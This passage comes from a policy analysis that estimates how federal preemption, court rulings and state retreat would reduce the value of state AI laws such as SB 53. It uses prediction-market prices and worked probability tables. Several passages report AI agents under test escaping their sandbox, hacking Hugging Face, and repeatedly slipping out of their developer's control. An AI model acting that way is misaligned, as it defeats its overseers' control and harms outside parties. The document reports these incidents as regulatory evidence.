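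Party control is another reason to keep the estimate below the historical rate. Republicans held both chambers of Congress when the three overrides passed in 1998, 2003 and 2016. Democratic presidents signed two of them, so divided government does not rule out an override, but each time the party that controlled Congress wanted it. In 2027 the White House will push hardest for preemption, but Democrats will decide which bills get a vote.

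Fu and Phillips-Robins give a reason to lean the other way. They find that Congress is most likely to act when conflicting state laws are multiplying but none is entrenched, and when companies fear more state rules more than a single federal one. That describes 2027 fairly well. Food makers reached that point in the late 1980s, when many states were considering labeling bills. The George H. W. Bush administration doubted the need for preemption but supported the federal bill after members of Congress wrote tough rules into it and let states enforce them. H.R. 9925 proposes much the same trade. Fu and Phillips-Robins also named transparency rules for AI developers as a natural place for federal regulation, and perhaps preemption, to begin.

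On balance, the history supports the 10% estimate for a narrow ceiling, and it makes the top of the range, 18%, more plausible than the bottom, 5%. It also supports treating a federal floor as a serious possibility. Since 1965 Congress has often set a minimum standard and let states exceed it, as in the Clean Water Act, and the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations judged that such laws had affected federal-state relations more than total preemption had.

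The other two routes, state retreat and lawsuits, have less history. A state that drops its own law leaves no federal statute to count, so the estimates for state retreat rest on the record since 2025. The estimate for lawsuits again depends heavily on the comparison group. Companies have challenged only a small part of the 150 state AI laws passed by July 2026. But at least two of the seven best-known laws that put duties on developers, Colorado's 2024 act and California's AB 2013, have drawn a suit. The other five are SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois act, SB 942 and the Texas statute. The 30% chance of a suit over a frontier law matches the rate among these seven.

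### What the prediction markets say

On a prediction market, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a rough probability. Much of the trading on AI preemption has been on Manifold, which uses play money. In November 2025, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) put the chance that Congress would pass a preemption law by the end of the current Congress at 38%, with six traders. By March 2026 it was at 24%, with 13 traders.

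The rule for settling the question is broad enough to count a law that penalizes states for regulating AI without forbidding them to, preempts only some kinds of AI rules, or adds federal rules of its own. One example given with the question is a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that would shield developers from state law in certain narrow circumstances. A floor would presumably count too, but executive orders and implied preemption do not. A trader who thought SB 53 was perfectly safe could therefore still have bought "yes" at 24%.

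The March price is also out of date. The question had about ten months left then and has one now. If the risk had been spread evenly over those months, 24% would have shrunk to about 3% by early December. No preemption bill is near a vote, so 1% is a better estimate. The question closes on the day the new Congress begins, so its price doesn't measure the risk of preemption in 2027 and 2028.

The market on the 2025 moratorium, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), had more traders (61) and settled as "no". One trader who bet against the moratorium argued that the Byrd Rule blocked it, so it could pass only if the Senate in effect ended the filibuster. The parliamentarian then cleared a rewritten version, and the moratorium failed for other reasons. The trader's winning bet is therefore not evidence that the Byrd Rule would block the next attempt.

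An estimator should ignore the 50% price on Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* (2025), even though the question concerns one law and nearly the right period. Only one person had traded, for a tiny sum. That trader bought "no" because the question's AI-generated description gave the wrong deadline, then sold after the question's author admitted the mistake, so the price reflects nobody's opinion. In April 2026 Manifold still showed one trader and 50%. The estimates above imply about 10% for the same question, with 2% from a broad ceiling and 8% from a narrow one, after allowing for a one-in-five chance that SB 53 survives the narrow ceiling.

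Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025) had five traders and a price of 34% in December 2025, far above the 2% estimated here. The question runs to the end of 2029, a year beyond the estimate, and it could also resolve yes if a court ruled against state AI regulation in general or if states that regulate lost more than $10 billion in federal money. The price dates from the weeks when Trump was signing his executive order, before Democrats won Congress. These differences could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. I left the estimate unchanged because five people betting play money are too few to justify revising it.

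Other forecasting questions cover federal AI rules rather than preemption. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* tracks a question on Kalshi, a real-money exchange. In early June 2026 it stood at 17% on about $7,100 of trading, $31 of it in the previous day. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had 34 traders and stood at 26% in May. It had jumped after news that the White House was considering an order to vet new models, so much of that price probably reflected the chance of an executive order, which can't preempt SB 53. Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, which covered laws passed by the end of 2025, stood at 5% with four forecasters in January of that year.

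Questions like these can only set an upper limit on the chance that Congress will replace state frontier laws with federal duties. A statute that did so would probably have settled the Kalshi question as "yes", so a trader who believed the market price should have put the chance of such a statute in 2026 at 17% or less.

A written judgment with reasons may be more useful than any of these prices. In late 2025 LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, judged that the push for federal preemption would most likely fail, citing polarization and the difficulty of finding a deal acceptable to both industry and its opponents. That agrees with this report's estimate of an 80% chance that no moratorium or replacement statute becomes law before 2029.

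### From any preemption to one law

If someone opens a market with Manifold's broad rule for the new Congress, using its price for SB 53 requires estimating what share of the "yes" outcomes would cancel SB 53. The table shows this calculation with the estimates for the period through 2028. It adds a fifth outcome, a statute that preempts state rules only on some other AI subject, such as chatbots or deepfakes. The 8% for that outcome and the chances that each law would be canceled are judgments.

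| Outcome that would settle the market as "yes" | Chance | SB 53's main duties fall | AB 2013 falls | A state chatbot law falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Broad ceiling | 2% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Narrow ceiling on frontier rules | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Floor | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preemption on another AI subject only | 8% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Total | 28% | 12% | 5% | about 6% |

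The broad question would have a probability of 28%, and SB 53 would lose its main duties in 12 of those 28 percentage points, or 43%. The share is about 18% for AB 2013 and 20% for a chatbot law. If the market traded at 40% and the estimator trusted it, the chance that Congress cancels SB 53's main duties would be 0.43 × 40%, or about 17%. The estimator would still have to add the chances of a court ruling or a state retreat, because the market's rule excludes both.

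The 43% holds only while the mix of likely bills stays the same. If the price rises because a chatbot bill with a preemption clause clears a committee, the increase belongs in the last outcome and SB 53 is as safe as before. If it rises because the White House endorses H.R. 9925, most of the increase should go to the narrow ceiling, and four fifths of that counts against SB 53.

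## What remains of a state law after preemption

If Congress cancels SB 53's main duties in January 2028, the act will already have been in force for two years, and federal rules may have some of the same effects afterwards. The retained share has to include the effects from both periods. It is easier to estimate for the duty to publish a framework than for the other duties, because the frameworks are public and most of what else companies have done under SB 53 is confidential.

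### What SB 53 has done in eleven months

Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI updated its framework on December 30. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how developers revise these documents, found that Anthropic's rules for revising its framework follow the act's wording almost exactly. Anthropic also moved some security audit commitments from its older voluntary policy into the compliance framework, and California can fine the company for breaking them.

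SB 53 did not create the practice of publishing frameworks. Twelve developers published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, most of them before SB 53 existed. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, acknowledges that the major developers had already made this an industry practice. SB 53 adds legal force and requires companies to publish even if they would rather not. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill pointed out, however, that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, and Bullock thinks xAI complies with a "barebones" framework, written in general terms, that the state has no realistic way to improve.

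Companies may also have begun to treat the legal minimum as a target. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. Its 2026 version promises a discussion at least every twelve months, and Microsoft wrote in its change log that it changed the schedule to "align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both call for yearly reviews.

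Incident reporting has probably added very little. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the hack arguably falls outside all three state laws. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply, and the hack may not have shown the materially higher risk of catastrophe that this category requires. A report would have revealed little anyway. Under the codified section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies,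 a "short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally.

The office keeps the reports confidential and has published no count, so the total isn't known outside the state government. It must start giving anonymized totals to the governor and legislature in 2027. There are no public figures on compliance staff either, so an estimate shouldn't give staffing separate weight.

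Enforcement is just as hard to see. In February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it had complied, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026). No public penalty has followed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

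On this record, the framework duty has produced a fair part of its first year's value and the incident duty almost none. The main unknown is the value of the confidential summaries of in-house risks. The state could learn something from them that it would not otherwise know, but Arnold and Llerena warn that such information is much less useful if it stays inside a state agency with little power to act on it.

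### How much of the federal text came from the states

There is strong evidence that state laws shaped the wording of the federal bills. Bullock describes some of the transparency provisions in the June House draft as "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. The July bill, H.R. 9925, came only 17 days after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act and moved closer to the newer state laws on incident deadlines, ownership filings and audits.

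It is less clear that state laws are the reason a federal bill exists. Representative Trahan wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the draft. But Representative Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that overrides state laws, and he accepted federal duties to get one. State laws gave him something to override and gave Trahan a concession to offer in return for those duties. Without the frontier laws, he would still have wanted to override Colorado's act and others, but he would have had less reason to accept rules on catastrophic risk in exchange.

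A federal bill written without any state models would probably still have required published frameworks, since companies already wrote them and the European code required them. It would have been less likely to include the incident definitions and ownership filings. The state laws have no counterpart to the federal bill's licensed assessors, minimum standards or power to suspend a model. A reasonable guess is that the state laws account for 25% to 50% of the value of the federal duties, with 40% as a single figure.

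The retained share counts the whole federal rule, which is the right measure for someone who wants to know how well the public will be protected after preemption. A donor deciding whether to pay for a state campaign should count only the part of the federal rule that would not have existed without the state law. This "credited share" is never higher than the retained share.

### Suits that need no AI law

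Preemption clauses usually spare laws that apply to every business, and states have started to use those laws against AI companies. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All eight suits rest on statutes against unfair and deceptive business practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it rushed safety testing and let harm to minors spread.

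Arkansas also alleges negligence, public nuisance, defective design and violations of its children's privacy statute. Montana adds a claim under its consumer privacy law, and Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents. None of the eight states has a frontier law, but Arizona's complaint addresses the same subject by accusing OpenAI of deceiving consumers about the security of its test environments. The states want injunctions that could halt advanced testing until the company adopts specific safeguards, a remedy that SB 53 does not provide.

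California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53, even though the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which comes close to what SB 53 penalizes. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state sue over conduct that another statute forbids. The state seeks $2,500 per violation and orders for monitoring and secure testing (Bonk 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, though a court may find far more violations under the older law.

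General law has a serious weakness as a substitute because an attorney general has to know something went wrong before suing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts and redacted messages. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, a subpoena revealed what SB 53's reporting rule did not, but only after a victim had noticed the attack.

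An estimator should not count suits under general law in the share of SB 53's value that survives preemption, because those suits would be possible without SB 53. Where general law already covers the same conduct, SB 53's starting value should be lower. One small exception is that a framework published under SB 53 is a public statement, which an attorney general can cite in a deception case after the publishing duty ends. If companies then publish less, these cases will become harder to bring.

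Some federal preemption clauses might also cover general state laws. Under H.R. 9925, a court would probably let a consumer protection suit proceed. The June draft, however, would have banned state rules "specifically regulating" development, and OpenAI could have argued that an order to monitor models during training was such a rule, even though the underlying statute applied to every business. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, which should help keep any preemption clause from covering such suits. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for AI rules that would leave state regulation alone and let states enforce the federal rules, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

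### Clauses that accept federal rules

The three acts have clauses that accept an equivalent federal standard, but these raise the share of a law's value that survives preemption only in some outcomes. They help most if a federal agency, rather than Congress, sets a standard for incident reports. Under SB 53, a company that chooses to follow a federal standard the state has designated, and then breaks it, also breaks state law. California could therefore still fine the company, and the reporting duty would keep nearly all its value.

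The clause would have no effect under a statute like H.R. 9925, which bars state rules on incident reports outright. SB 53's separate statement that it yields to federal preemption also doesn't change the share of the law that would remain.

Even without preemption, Illinois could accept a federal standard in place of its whole act. The share of the act's effect that remained would then depend on how good the federal audits were.

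### Why the share may be low

Federal duties can match the state ones on paper but be weaker in practice. Bullock found that the June draft let the responsible office penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but left unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's precautions inadequate. The Commerce Department would run the program, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. H.R. 9925 would reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, but the attorneys general could not write the minimum standards themselves if the department delayed them or set them low.

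A federal ceiling also blocks later, stronger state laws, and Bullock considers this a greater loss than the loss of existing laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in 2025 that copying SB 53 into federal law could lock in a weak standard. State legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can correct a law quickly, whereas Congress may take years even when everyone agrees on the change.

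The Hugging Face attack is a good example of why laws need corrections. About a month after disclosing it, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A federal ceiling would have made that request pointless, even if the legislature had agreed to it.

A federal ceiling stops a state from adding duties later. Suppose SB 53 is worth 100 units over the horizon, and there is a 40% chance that California would later add duties worth another 50. Those possible additions have an expected value of 20 units. A ceiling with federal duties identical to SB 53's would preserve 100 of the 120 units, so the surviving share would be 0.83 rather than 1. The loss would be smaller if a federal agency could update the rules itself.

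Companies may also drop practices once no law requires them. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting those, companies strengthened or added slightly more commitments than they cut back, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. (Language models assisted with the coding, and no second person checked it independently, though the direction of the finding held when different models repeated it.)

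The figures show no clear effect from SB 53. Among companies that explained their revisions, weakening made up 78% of the changes in the three revisions completed before January 2026 and 72% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to separate the law's effect from chance. In June 2026, xAI, which never published such explanations, replaced a numerical limit on its models' dishonesty with a general criterion. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material change to a framework, and Zhu found none from xAI. A court might not consider xAI's changes material, and California has taken no public action on them.

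Promises to stop development have been the least durable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They did so while SB 53 was in force or about to be, so there is little reason to expect companies to keep much of what the act added once it is gone. A plausible guess is that they would keep a fifth of it during a moratorium that lasts several years.

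### When the share exceeds 1

Under a federal floor, the public is at least as well protected as before. A federal ceiling can also improve on the state laws if the federal rules are strong enough. Bullock's main argument for a federal system is that the Commerce Department can write detailed rules and has more experience running complex programs than any state. Under the June draft, the department could have set the "minimum quality" of a framework, which would have dealt with documents like xAI's.

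A federal licensing office could also improve audits, because it could revoke the license of an auditor who approved everything. In Illinois the developer will pay its own auditor, and the act gives the state no explicit power to write auditing rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome, with little to restrain them except the possibility of a lawsuit after something goes wrong. The federal advantage has narrowed since Bullock wrote. California enacted two bills on state oversight of independent AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026).

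The table shows the shares for SB 53's framework duty if Congress acts in January 2028. It assumes that value accrues evenly from 2026 through 2030 and that federal duties begin a year after enactment. While no rule applies, companies keep a fifth of what SB 53 added. A weak federal rule is worth half as much per year as SB 53, and a strong one is worth 1.5 times as much.

| Outcome | Retained share | Credited share |
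|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling with a weak federal rule | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling with a strong federal rule | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Floor with a strong federal rule | 1.20 | 0.84 |

In each row, 0.40 comes from the two years before Congress acts. With a strong ceiling, 2028 adds 0.04 while companies wait for the federal duties, and the federal rule adds 0.60 over the last two years. The credited share includes only 40% of that 0.60. Under a floor, the credited share stays below 1 even though SB 53 remains in force, because most of the federal rule's protection would have existed without SB 53. None of the rows includes the loss of later state amendments, which would lower the two ceiling figures.

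The same ratio works badly for incident reports. SB 53's reporting duty has added almost nothing, while H.R. 9925 would cover loss of control even when nobody was hurt. The ratio could be 5 or 10, mostly because the starting value is so small. Here the estimator should compare the values of the state and federal rules directly.

### Whether state laws provoke preemption

If state laws cause Congress to preempt, part of the threat of preemption is a drawback of passing them. The complaint that states are creating a patchwork supports this view. The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, warned that California's rules would spread to the whole country and called on Congress to step in, listing SB 53 among the reasons.

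Its evidence, however, was mostly about other laws. The largest cost it cited, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year for local agencies, came from a bill on automated decisions. Its example of a small company's burden was $6,000 in legal fees for changing a privacy policy, which doesn't show what a frontier law would cost. Its specific objection to SB 53 was that the bill didn't make clear which developers counted as large, but the revenue threshold in the enacted version does.

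The timing also suggests that frontier laws weren't the original cause of the push for preemption. The House voted for the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier law, and the signed version of Executive Order 14365 singled out Colorado's discrimination law. OpenAI, which must comply with all three frontier laws, has backed the stronger versions in New York and Illinois. It calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the national standard. OpenAI's support is some evidence that similar state laws don't trouble the companies much, although it also wants a national law and might turn against a state that departed from the pattern.

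H.R. 9925 is the exception, since its sponsors wrote the preemption clause with the three frontier laws in mind. But the bill would also impose federal duties that the states helped bring about. An estimator who blames state laws for raising the chance of a ceiling should also credit them for their part in those duties. Counting only one of these effects would bias the estimate.

A reasonable estimate is that a state law setting its own thresholds or banning the release of certain models would raise the chance of a federal ceiling by two to five percentage points, because companies could then point to a real conflict between frontier laws. A fourth copy of SB 53 would probably raise it by less than one point.

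## Three worked estimates

Most of the fight over preemption concerns frontier transparency laws like SB 53, rules against discrimination by AI systems, and laws that protect minors from chatbots. The estimates below cover the five years from January 2027 to December 2031. Federal action and lawsuits reduce the expected value of a law like SB 53 by about 8%, a copy of Colorado's 2024 act by about 35%, and a chatbot law by about 10%.

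### A frontier transparency law

The starting figures in the table are rough guesses that an informed observer might make. The adjusted figures are those guesses corrected for the evidence on bans, federal bills, executive pressure and courts.

| Outcome | Starting chance | Starting share | Adjusted chance | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal displacement | 70% | 1.0 | 56% | 1.0 |
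| Replacement statute that cancels the main duties, by end of 2028 | 12% | 0.9 | 10% | 0.7 |
| Federal floor, or a ceiling that spares the law | 6% | 1.1 | 8% | 1.1 |
| Moratorium by end of 2028 | 2% | 0.3 | 2% | 0.3 |
| Court ruling against a main duty | 5% | 0.4 | 7% | 0.9 |
| State retreat | 5% | 0.4 | 2% | 0.7 |
| Ceiling or moratorium in 2029–2031 | not counted | | 15% | 0.8 |

Under the starting figures, the law keeps 0.92 of its value, a discount of 8%. The discount would be 24% if a replacement statute, a moratorium, a court ruling and a state retreat were all counted as total losses. Most of the 16-point gap comes from the replacement statute. It has a 12% chance, but federal duties would preserve nine tenths of the law's value, so it adds 1.2 points to the discount instead of 12. Partial survival in the other three outcomes accounts for 4.6 points of the gap, and the gain from a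 federal floor accounts for 0.6.

The adjusted figures also give 0.92. That is partly luck, because nearly every row changed.

**Replacement statute.** The 10% is the earlier estimate for SB 53. The next row combines the 2% chance of a narrow ceiling whose wording spares the act with the 6% chance of a floor.

The share of 0.7 uses the same assumptions as the earlier shares for SB 53's framework duty, except that only one year of value, or 0.20, has accrued when Congress acts in January 2028. Company practice adds 0.04 during 2028, and three years of federal rules add 0.60, halfway between a weak rule and a strong one, for a total of 0.84.

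A ceiling would block later state additions. These are worth 20 units and the law is worth 100, so the ceiling leaves 84 of the combined 120 units, or 0.7.

**Floor and moratorium.** A strong federal floor would add 30 units of protection over three years, and a weak one would add none. On average, the public would have 135 units instead of 120, a ratio of about 1.1. A moratorium in January 2028 would leave the first year's 20 units and a fifth of the remaining 80, for a total of 36 out of 120, a ratio of 0.3.

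**Court ruling.** The chance that a court blocks a main duty through 2028 is 9%, or 7% after removing cases in which Congress cancels the duty anyway. The starting estimate that 0.4 of the law's value would survive a ruling is far too low, because the duty most at risk is the public risk summary. If the summary makes up a third of the law's value and a court blocks it for the last three of the five years, the law loses 0.2 of its value when every developer stops publishing, but very little when the ruling protects only the company that sued. A surviving share of 0.9 is between these two cases.

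**State retreat.** The estimate falls from 5% to 2%, the figure given earlier for states like California. A retreat there would most likely weaken a single provision and leave most of the law in place.

**After 2028.** The estimates so far stop at the end of 2028, three years before the horizon ends. A 12% chance of a ceiling or moratorium over two years is about 6% a year. Continuing that rate for three more years, in the 88% of futures where neither has happened, gives a 15% chance. Most of that is the chance of a ceiling, because Republicans could pass a ban by the method Senator Cruz used in 2025 only if they won the presidency, the House and at least six more Senate seats. A loss in mid-2030 would come after 70% of the horizon had passed, so the share is about 0.8. The table includes no federal floor after 2028, which makes the discount slightly too high.

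### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the discount that results from changing one input at a time. The ranges come from the earlier estimates, except the 2029–2031 range, which is a guess.

| Input | Favorable value | Discount | Unfavorable value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ceiling by 2028 | 5% | 6% | 18% | 10% |
| Quality of the federal rules under that ceiling | Always strong | 5% | Always weak | 10% |
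| Chance of a loss in 2029–2031 | 5% | 6% | 25% | 10% |
| Chance of a moratorium by 2028 | 1% | 7% | 4% | 9% |
| Chance of a floor or a ceiling that spares the law | 14% | 7% | 4% | 8% |
| Chance of a court ruling, before the cut for overlap | 4% | 8% | 15% | 8% |
| Chance of state retreat | 1% | 8% | 4% | 9% |

The discount depends as much on the quality of the federal rules as on the chance that Congress passes them, and it also depends on when the rules take effect. H.R. 9925 gives the Commerce Department 180 days for each of three sets of rules, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), while ARI expects the market for outside assessors to take years to set up. If the federal rules took effect two years after enactment instead of one, the ceiling's share would fall to about 0.57 and the discount would rise to 9%.

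Analysts disagree about how much the new Congress will do. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, written early in 2026, Leicht predicted a short window for AI legislation after the midterms. He thought the president would probably sign whatever came out of it, since vetoing a rare consensus could hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances in 2028. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, written after the election, calls preemption by Congress "far less likely" and gridlock a real possibility.

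The disagreement changes the discount by about three points. If Leicht is right, a ceiling might have an 18% chance and a floor 16%, and the discount would be between 9% and 10% because the two partly cancel out. With 5% for a ceiling and 4% for a floor, the discount would be 7%. Leicht's worry about quality matters more for the estimate. He warned that haggling could produce broad preemption with no real federal rules, in exchange for narrow measures on current harms. For SB 53, that would amount to a moratorium.

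A donor deciding whether to fund a state law should use the credited share, which is 0.4 for a ceiling by 2028, 0.8 for a floor and 0.7 for a loss after 2028. Using it raises the discount to about 15%. That is a larger effect than any single change in the table has, so anyone quoting a discount should state which kind of share it uses.

The discount would be 1% if every input took its favorable value and 20% if every input took its unfavorable value. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so 4% to 14% is a reasonable range. The arithmetic gives 7.9%, but reporting that figure would be false precision because the largest inputs are judgments that could easily be off by half.

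The estimate also varies by state. In a Republican-led state, the chance of retreat is 15%. A legislature that gives way to the White House would probably drop the whole law, which leaves the same 0.3 as a moratorium. The discount there for a copy of SB 53 is about 18%.

An estimate for a campaign to pass such a law can easily count White House pressure twice. Suppose a frontier bill in a state like Utah would have a 40% chance of passing if the White House stayed out, and 20% given the pressure it is likely to apply. If the law would be worth 100 units, the campaign's expected result is 100 × 0.20 × 0.82, or about 16 units. The 0.82 applies the 18% discount, which covers only what happens after the governor signs. Halving the result again "because the White House might stop it" would give 8, but the 20% already accounts for that pressure.

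### The same estimate in June 2025 and October 2026

The estimate has changed a lot in 18 months. The next table shows it for a law like SB 53 at five dates, each with a five-year horizon. For the 2025 dates, only the chance of a moratorium changes, and the other risks take the same share of what remains after that risk as they do now. This is crude, because no one had yet written a replacement bill like H.R. 9925, but those risks are small compared with the chance of a moratorium.

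| Date | Chance of a moratorium | Chance of a ceiling that cancels the law | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| June 29, 2025 | 50% | 5% | 41% |
| July 2, 2025 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Late October 2026 | 4% | 17% | 12% |
| December 2026 | 2% | 10% | 8% |

In early June 2025 the ban still had to get past the Senate's budget rules. Vance said that month he did not expect it to survive into the final bill, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*. A 20% chance of the ban becoming law would have been a defensible estimate. Then the parliamentarian cleared a rewritten version, and on June 29 Cruz and Blackburn made their deal.

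Even then, there was reason not to put the probability of a ban much above 50%. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* named five Republican senators who had raised concerns, one more than opponents needed to remove the ban. A ban would have arrived before SB 53 took effect, so the law would have kept perhaps a tenth of its value if California complied. But there was perhaps a one-in-five chance that California would refuse the federal money and enforce the law anyway, which brings the retained share under a ban to about 0.25.

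Two days later the Senate deleted the ban. Project Liberty's *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws* (2025) describes the ban as going from likely to dead in a few days. An estimate that used the June 29 figure a week later would have been about four times too high.

Old forecasts stay online and are easy to mistake for current ones. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), a crowd forecast on the ban, shows a 3% chance, unchanged over the previous month. The question opened on June 6, so a forecast unchanged for a month almost certainly dates from after the July 1 vote. The 3% therefore probably reflects the known result and is not evidence that forecasters predicted the ban's defeat. Before using any probability, an estimator should check its date and what has happened since.

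In October 2026 control of Congress was uncertain. An estimator could have given Democrats an even chance of winning both chambers. If they won both, the chances would be the same as today's, which are 10% for a ceiling that cancels SB 53, 2% for a moratorium, and 8% for a floor or a ceiling that spares the law. If Republicans kept at least one chamber, reasonable estimates would have been 24%, 6% and 6%, in the same order. The 24% is close to the historical rate of 27% for preemption bills that received a committee vote. Obernolte and Trahan still agreed on a text at that point.

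Averaging the two cases gives a discount of 12%, which fell to 8% after the election. That is a change of about four points, compared with about 30 when the Cruz–Blackburn deal collapsed. A discount goes out of date fastest when a ban is in a bill that is about to pass.

### A rule against algorithmic discrimination

Suppose another state, whose governor has doubts about the law, now adopts Colorado's 2024 act as it first passed. The act imposed a duty of care against discrimination and required impact assessments, risk management programs and notices to consumers. Assume the notices make up a quarter of the act's value.

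| Outcome | Chance | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 45% | 1.0 |
| Moratorium or broad ceiling by end of 2028 | 4% | 0.3 |
| Court blocks the main duties | 20% | 0.4 |
| State retreat under a lawsuit or federal pressure | 25% | 0.25 |
| Federal override in 2029–2031 | 6% | 0.8 |

The table gives 0.65, a 35% discount, little of which comes from Congress. A narrow ceiling like H.R. 9925 covers only catastrophic risk, so the 4% is made up of the moratorium and the broad ceiling, at 2% each. The share is low because neither would replace the state's discrimination rules with federal ones. The 6% for later years continues the same yearly rate.

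Courts are a much larger risk. State laws that control what models produce have about a 30% chance of losing a main duty in court through 2028, and xAI argued that Colorado's act in effect controlled model output. The table uses 20% because a state that faces a lawsuit may rewrite its law before a judge rules. A ruling against the act would remove the duty of care and the assessments, which make up three quarters of its value. They would be gone for perhaps four fifths of the horizon, so the act would keep 0.4 of its value.

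The 25% chance of state retreat is the weakest number. It is higher than the 7% used for a frontier law in a state with a doubtful governor because the president's order singles out Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination, the Justice Department has joined a suit over that act, and Colorado, the only state to pass such an act, has abandoned it. One case is not enough to put the chance above half. If the governor firmly supported the act, 5% would be more suitable, and the chance of a court ruling would rise to 28% because more suits would continue to a decision. The discount would then be about 25%.

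### How the estimate compares with Colorado's experience

Colorado's legislature replaced the act before it took effect. The new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the risk management programs, and keeps mainly the notices, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). It also excludes many uses, including chat tools that do not make consequential decisions about individuals, as Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* explains.

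If the notices are worth a quarter of the original act and start on January 1, 2027, instead of June 30, 2026, about 20% of the act's value remains over five years. It could be less, since in October the state was still writing the rules and xAI's suit was still keeping enforcement suspended (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

The state was expected to keep 65% of the act's value and kept 20%. A single case can't refute an estimate that put the chance of losing the main duties, in court or through retreat, at 45%. But the comparison also makes the estimate look better than it should, because the 25% for retreat already reflects Colorado. Someone who used 7% for retreat in December 2025 would have arrived at a discount of about 21%.

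The larger error would have been setting the act's starting value too high. Governor Polis had disliked the act since signing it. In September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that Colorado's own leaders were already considering revisions, and that autumn Polis convened a working group to rewrite it. All of this happened before the executive order, so a careful estimator would have lowered the act's value to reflect the state's own doubts before applying any preemption discount.

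Accounts differ on how much the federal government influenced the rewrite. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, calls Colorado the first legal victory for the Justice Department's AI task force and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement". Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* also describes the governor as probably responding to the lawsuit and federal pressure.

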